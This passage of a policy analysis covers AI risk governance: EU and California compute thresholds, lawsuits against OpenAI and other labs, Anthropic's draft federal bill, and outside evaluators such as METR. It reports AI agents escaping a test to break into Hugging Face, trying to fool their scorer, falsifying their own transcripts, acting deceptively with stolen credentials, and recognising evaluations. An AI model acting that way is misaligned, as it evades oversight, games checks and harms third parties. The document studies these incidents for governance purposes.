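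Researchers have begun to survey the people who bear the risk. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes an October 2023 survey of AI experts and American voters. Both groups rated the likelihood of 18 dangers from advanced AI from 0% to 100%, and their impact from negligible to catastrophic. They then chose whether technology companies, national governments, or international treaties, organisations and NGOs should manage the risks. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a nationally representative American survey, also from 2023, to examine how people's perceived risk and their trust in government, companies and AI systems relate to their support for weaker or stronger regulation.

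These questions measure how dangerous people think AI is and whom they trust with it, not how much danger they would accept. A voter who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% might accept only a 1% chance, or none. The question about who should manage the risks also lists national governments as a single option, so the answers don't distinguish people who want a legislature to set the limit from people who would leave it to a regulator.

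A survey of how much risk people will tolerate would have to present a trade-off, such as accepting a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people in return for faster development of medicines. That risk averages one death a year, and people might well answer differently if the risk were described that way. A citizens' assembly, in which a few dozen people hear evidence for several days before voting, could consider both descriptions. Its organisers would still choose the experts and the harms to discuss.

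## Numerical thresholds in European and Californian law

The European Union and California both wrote numerical thresholds into their AI laws. The most important threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, which determines which models and companies the law covers. Neither jurisdiction has set a limit on how much harm from AI is acceptable. Developers mostly judge for themselves how dangerous a covered model is and how much danger is too much.

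### Counting operations

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Two of them produce a prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The total is therefore about

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

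For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its threshold at 10²⁵ and California's SB 53 (2025) at 10²⁶, so the model exceeds only the European threshold. The table compares it with three other invented models, all trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Operations | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
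|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 200 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion, but only 30 billion in use for each token | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

The last model is below both thresholds because the calculation counts only the parameters in use, although it may well be more capable than the first. Both laws also count later training, so the first model would cross the European threshold if its lab used slightly more than 10²⁴ further operations to improve it.

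Legislators had good reasons to base thresholds on the number of training operations. A lab can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test, and cannot lower it by running a test badly. The thresholds also leave out small firms. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. These costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

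A fixed threshold also lets more dangerous models through as training becomes more efficient. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today will take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ in two years. It will be just as dangerous but well below the European threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. He argued that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two decisions are more consistent than they look, because a badly placed threshold does less damage in a law that mainly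 requires labs to disclose information.

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

### How a lab can rebut the European presumption

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands, and the lab must wait at least six months before asking again with new reasons.

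The burden of proof is therefore on the lab. But since the definition refers to the most advanced models, the burden becomes easier to meet as the field advances. A model that took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations could have been among the best in 2023 and be far behind by late 2026, and its lab could try to leave the category by showing that it had fallen behind. The evidence would probably be benchmark scores from tests the lab had run, so capability tests would still matter even though the number of operations determines which labs have to make the argument.

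The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. This partly answers the objection about efficient training, though in these cases the Commission has to show that the model belongs in the category.

The rules are looser for companies that modify somebody else's model. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, such a company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For the model with 200 billion parameters, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this, but could help an attacker more than a large improvement in the model's general ability.

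### What the Code of Practice leaves to the labs

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't set a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show this another way.

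The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. This limits the labs' power to choose what to measure. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but as a signatory it still has to assess large-scale manipulation.

For each risk, the signatory then writes its own tiers, mostly in terms of capability, and its own criteria for whether the risk is acceptable. It has to justify them, allow a margin for error and hold back a model that fails them. One lab could decide that doubling novices' success at a weapons task is unacceptable, while another could set the limit at a fivefold increase. Both would comply if they could defend their choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

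Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can order a lab to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. A lab with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Labs can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

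Formally, the labs set their thresholds and the AI Office can reject them. How much authority the labs have lost depends on how often it does so. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so an official who thinks a fivefold uplift is too lenient has to win that argument against people who know the model far better. Labs also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

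### SB 53 in California

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers of such models whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could therefore train the most capable model in the world and avoid most of the law, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic information about the model.

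The law also defines catastrophic risk numerically. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

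Like the figures in xAI's framework, these thresholds specify a severity but no probability, so each lab can decide for itself how likely an incident must be before the risk is "material". The single-incident rule also leaves out harm spread across many incidents. In the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, about 128 firms a year lose $0.8 million each. Even if AI made these attacks 20 times more common and total losses reached about $2 billion a year, no single attack would come close to meeting the definition.

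SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. The table compares what outsiders get in return for this freedom in California and in the EU.

| | EU, under the Act and the Code | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of the lab's framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks | The framework, with trade secrets removed, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model |
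| What the authorities get | The full framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents | Summaries of the risks from the lab's internal use of its models, normally every three months, and incident reports within 15 days |
| Power to test the model | Yes | None |
| Power to stop its release | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

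In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, the office receives a summary of the lab's assessment, so officials see the test results only if the lab volunteers them. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and only the attorney general can sue a lab for breaking SB 53. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year.

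*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends SB 53's basic design. They write that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that governments lack. Labs have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose it, while government bodies check their disclosures. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

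According to the Carnegie study, much depends on choices California has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Outsiders can hold a lab to a framework that specifies the tests, scores and safeguards, but not to one that reads only "we test for biological risks and respond appropriately." The study also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

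Others think SB 53's compliance checks are too weak for it to be a national model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which helps, but they can reveal only what someone inside the lab already knows, which doesn't include the results of tests the lab never ran.

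The later jobs of people who worked on the Carnegie study suggest that the pool of experts is small. One of its writers has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. All three may be scrupulous, but people from one small circle now advise on the law, administer it and work for the companies it covers.

### Rating the arrangements as legitimate authority

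In April 2026, before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing against political theorists' requirements for legitimate authority. Three of the six bear on the largest models: the EU AI Act, the UK's AI Security Institute and the labs' voluntary commitments. The institute tests models before release but cannot block them.

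| Requirement | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Labs' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people bound by decisions get reasons they could accept | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability: an independent body can get information, demand reasons and impose consequences | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility: outsiders can correct or halt the AI system | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
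| Non-domination: the people affected can contest decisions | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity: the lowest level of authority that can do the job does it | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience: the arrangement survives the failure of one part | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost does not rate SB 53 separately. He counts it as the first law to require incident reports for frontier models, but notes that it gives nobody authority over deployment.

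Rost's ratings of the EU are probably too harsh for frontier models. Much of his evidence concerns other products, such as the software that the Act classes as high-risk, whose makers mostly assess themselves. He also notes that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had appointed both national authorities the Act requires. But the AI Office supervises the largest models instead, and it now has the power to recall them. A similar power over medical devices is a large part of why Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong on both accountability and corrigibility.

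His complaint about access is more accurate. Critics said that companies had better access to the drafting of the Code of Practice than civil society groups did. The Code makes the Act's general duties specific, so the people whom a failure would harm had the least influence at the most important stage. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgment, based on a framework he designed, and that other analysts might disagree on the borderline ones.

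He also argues that disclosure, on which both laws depend heavily, stops working once models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. In research he cites, models recognised evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. A lab could then report its results in full and still mislead the public and regulators in Sacramento and Brussels. The AI Office's right to run its own tests helps only if the model doesn't recognise those too.

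### California v. OpenAI

Courts can judge a lab's safeguards without any threshold. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or obstruct a whole community. Neither law is specific to AI or depends on how many operations were used to train a model.

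According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, knew they could act destructively, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It found out about the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He summed up the legal standard as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

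The outcome depends on the meaning of "proper". In a nuisance case, California's judges weigh the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so OpenAI can argue that labs learn to make dangerous models safe by testing them. The state can reply that OpenAI could have run the same tests with no route to the internet. Neither side needs a probability or a score, though both may use them as evidence. A judge can also consider what happens inside a lab before release, whereas a threshold that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

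The case also shows how little the state learns from SB 53. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As enacted, SB 53 requires a lab to report a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. A lab must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test for such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither requirement may have covered many of the 80-plus cases. Bonta therefore had to use subpoenas, and he accuses OpenAI of answering them with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

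One allegation gives some weight to the thresholds and policies that labs write for themselves. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. If a court agrees, a state will be able to enforce a voluntary promise. But labs may respond by promising less, replacing claims a prosecutor could disprove, such as that tests run "under constant oversight", with vague ones, such as that the lab "takes oversight seriously".

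Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want the companies to halt further development. Unlike Bonta, they have to show that they themselves lost money or property, because they are private plaintiffs.

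Making safety policy through lawsuits is slow. A lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong, the state has the burden of proof, and a ruling on OpenAI's test procedures in the summer of 2026 would bind only OpenAI. But a judge, unlike the Office of Emergency Services, can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish.

### Proving an imminent catastrophe

A draft federal bill would close off part of this route. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. Under its central test, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack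 or an escape from its developer's control.

The draft uses the same figures as California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a lab has to assess and disclose. The draft would instead make them part of what the government must prove before it can act. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

The bill sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability, so the government's power to block a model would depend mostly on how a judge interpreted "imminent". Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack within a year that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the figure in the bill, but a judge could reasonably say that such an unlikely attack is not imminent. If another model were almost certain to enable an attack that killed 40 people and did little damage, the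 government could not block it at all, because the harm would fall below the bill's threshold.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Shakeel Hashim, Transformer, 2026) describes the procedure. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, the users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

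This is a heavier burden than the Supreme Court placed on OSHA in the benzene case, since OSHA could issue its rule first and defend it afterwards, using cautious assumptions. Commerce would have to win before it could stop anything. The lab it was trying to stop would hold most of the evidence and employ most of the people able to interpret it. Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but the lab could be paying them, and Commerce could not set standards for their work. How these evaluators should qualify is also disputed.

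Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports for frontier models, including SB 53. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would do much the same. But Anthropic's draft goes further and is written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than today. California might still be able to fine OpenAI for misleading the public, but a judge in San Francisco might no longer be able to suspend its models.

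Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. The US government had suspended one of Anthropic's models earlier in the year, and an official who can block a product without proving anything can use that power to punish a company or favour its rival. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears rules aimed at itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. A company spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

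A fear of arbitrary officials justifies a hearing before an independent judge. It doesn't justify letting the judge hear about only one side's losses, or making the government show that a catastrophe is imminent when a substantial risk of one might be reason enough to wait. Even less does it justify permanently barring Commerce from setting standards. With state laws overridden as well, only Congress could tighten the rules, and a figure that looked sensible in 2026 might stay in force for years while the models changed every few months.

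After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

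## Outside evaluators and proposals to license them

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department might first hear of an imminent catastrophe from an evaluator outside the lab. Two outside bodies already evaluate the most advanced models, though neither can stop a release. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for abilities such as hacking, often before release.

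### Who pays and who grants access

METR relies on donations from foundations, individuals and AISI, which British taxpayers fund. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but it uses the companies' models for free.

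Labs can influence evaluators more through access than they could through money, because METR can replace a donor but only OpenAI can let it test an unreleased OpenAI model. Both evaluators get such access by agreement, so a lab can set conditions or decline.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' reasoning. Each company decided which of its confidential evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the report. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This helps prevent leaks but limits how many colleagues can check the work. AISI publishes some findings and withholds details that are commercially sensitive or could help an attacker.

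Even with good access, evaluators depend on the lab's honesty. After reviewing Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. AISI accepts that its tests cannot establish that a model is safe.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. On 28 July METR published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer. The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These questions left out three topics from METR's list: whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI added a question about whether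 the test had contributed. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and plans to fix the problem.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their work. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The team questioned nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

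The team's main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited the team back twice, and the evidence improved a great deal.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 30% |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
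| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

The team discovered the gap by picking messages between agents at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. In the smaller set, they found the sender of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and got the 30% figure. In the final set, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them, and probably identified the sender of six more. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the outside evaluators would have written their report without most of the evidence.

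### What the agents wanted

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Mistakes in the test had given many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. However, they believed the scoring program would check the record of their work and reject any answer they got by cheating. OpenAI had not included this check.

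The agents therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. This was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

This changed the public account of the break-in. In July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions. A lab that accepts this explanation will lock up the solutions, but that does little about agents that already have them and want to deceive whoever checks their work. To deal with such agents, the lab has to remove impossible tasks and protect the scorer and the records it uses to monitor its agents. The team found that some agents had learned to falsify small parts of their own transcripts, though only in tests that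 were easy to spot.

The 60 and 30 figures are uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the team left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and had no time to check its classification of motives carefully. Sol had also taken part in the attack, with roughly 5% of the activity according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. The team found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it read about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review by the same kind of system suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan.

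The agents' behavior before the attack is better evidence of the motive. For more than a day, most of their activity on the main message board was on projects to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these projects.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day that the outside evaluators released their 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

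Several commenters on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong objected to the word "independent". They pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the dates it covered, had agreed the questions, held a right to redact and could refuse to invite the same investigators next time. The dates excluded the days after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems. One commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Others replied that OpenAI had widened the team's access twice, and that the report was much better than having only the company's account.

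METR supplied the best evidence for the critics. The team wrote that they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who could demand documents would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do that job, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

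### Groundwork for laws, or cover for the labs

Supporters of evaluators argue that lawmakers can more easily require a test if somebody already knows how to run it. METR's history supports this argument. In 2023 it published the basic elements of responsible scaling policies, the forerunners of today's frontier safety frameworks. Several labs adopted such policies voluntarily, and California now requires large developers to publish a framework. METR has also offered to help governments and other auditors run tests it designs, as it explained in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*.

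Evaluators can also get a lab to change its practices without power over it. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such training for its strongest models.

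Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think that evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that testing does little good unless a law requires the lab to act on the results, and that the money and talent spent on it could have gone into campaigning for such a law. They also think testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the lab carries on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, when the lab should have to show that its research won't kill everyone. Labs can also point to their cooperation with outside experts, many of whom used to work for them, and the public may take the experts' silence about extinction as reassurance.

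Others reply that evaluators did not create this burden of proof. In countries such as Britain and the United States, a product is generally legal until legislators restrict it, and they want evidence before doing so. They also say that, as in financial regulation, so few people have the skills that it is hard to stop staff from moving between labs and evaluators.

The complaint that no law attaches consequences to test results has weakened since August 2026, when the European AI Office gained the power to restrict or recall a model. The complaint about silence is harder to answer. The critics report that insiders fear losing access if they speak against a lab. This is hearsay, but METR described a milder form of the same pressure when it remarked on its own drafting.

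In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time OpenAI released its o1 model, Anton Leicht worries about the results that evaluators publicise. Alarming results attract attention, and a model that schemes in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes in 50%. Such a result can also suit the lab, because a model that could help a hacker sounds worth paying for. The lab decides what access to give evaluators and which findings to feature in its system card.

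This explanation works best when an alarming result costs the lab nothing, which was not true of Astra.

Leicht's second worry is that people will get used to ignoring the tests. If evaluators report frightening abilities but the lab releases the model anyway and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite the episode against a more serious warning later. He suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, made by the evaluators or by someone else, ranging from no release to release without limits. Outsiders could then check who had raised a false alarm. He also wants to separate evaluators from the groups that lobby for compulsory testing, because the same donors often fund both.

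### Private verifiers with a public licence

One proposal would give private evaluators a formal role in regulation. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes its main versions. Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators, hold them to safety standards and make AI developers pay for their oversight. Dean Ball has argued for what he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. In general, the state chooses the outcomes, and licensed "independent verification organizations" compete to certify that developers achieve them.

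Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand AI better than officials do and could update their tests faster than a legislature can rewrite rules. Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but AI developers, unlike banks, would hire their own supervisors.

California has passed a law on such verifiers, SB 813, but it is much weaker than its backers first wanted. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The original version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to set standards and certify models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). Developers that met the standards could have gained protection from lawsuits over harm.

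Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies when it writes the criteria. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

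Developers do not have to hire a verifier. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as evidence but does not decide the case. Verifiers must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require them to publish their findings about individual models, so a lab could fail an audit without the public knowing.

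A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade association opposed both bills, saying California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them and urged Congress to adopt mandatory requirements based on capability.

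Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.

### Developers choosing their own referees

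LawAI objects that under these plans the developer would usually choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. Verifiers would compete for customers, and a developer with a risky model has reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

California tries to limit this by letting a verifier charge market rates but not letting the payment depend on the result. But if two verifiers each charge $2 million, and one fails 25% of the models it examines while the other fails 2%, a lab can pay the strict verifier in full and hire the lenient one the next year, and both verifiers know this when they write their reports.

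The state can withdraw a verifier's designation, but it first has to notice that the verifier is lenient. If a lenient verifier approves 20 models a year and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, about 98% of years will pass without a disaster. To detect the leniency, the state would have to retest some of the models, which requires the expertise it hoped to get from the private sector. It would be simpler for the state to assign a verifier to each lab and collect the fee itself. The state would still get private expertise, but a lab could no longer reward leniency with repeat business.

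LawAI prefers to make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they get it wrong. For example, an insurer that covers $1 billion of damage and expects a disaster once in 100 years must charge at least $10 million a year. If better safeguards reduce the chance to once in 500 years, it can charge $2 million, and the developer saves $8 million a year in premiums by adopting them. An insurer that approves weak safeguards to win customers will eventually have to pay for the damage.

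But when disasters are rare, an insurer could collect premiums for decades before anyone discovers that they were too low. To set them, it would need the kind of probability that SaferAI's modellers struggled to estimate for ordinary ransomware. The insurer also has no financial stake in damage above the policy limit. If a disaster causes $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the premium reflects only 1% of the harm. A legislature that made insurance compulsory would have to decide how much cover to require, and insurers might refuse to sell enough to match the worst cases.

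## The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the classified benchmark of 2026

While American legislators were still debating licensed verifiers, the Trump administration set up its own federal review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to design a way for labs to submit new models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export control, to cut off Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. The classified test was not due until August, and officials published no other threshold that the model had crossed.

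### Who tests and who decides

Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop the benchmark: the Treasury, the Pentagon through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the agency that defends civilian networks. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department. A model above the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model exceeds it, or both.

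| Power | Who holds it under the order |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | The president, who limited the benchmark to cyber capabilities |
| Measuring | The security agencies, with classified tests |
| Setting the threshold | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Deciding what follows | The lab, which may take part or not, and officials, who help choose who gets the model early |
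| Contesting the result | Nobody has a right to do so under the order |

A lab that takes part lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before the lab plans to release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks. The order sets no length for the partners' early access. If a lab gave officials 30 days and its partners another 30, the public would wait two months.

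One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This only stops officials from citing the order as the legal basis for a licence, because another clause preserves every power departments already have under other laws.

The benchmark also covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The order covers only cybersecurity, and the testing is voluntary.

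### The directive of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was on sale to the public. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

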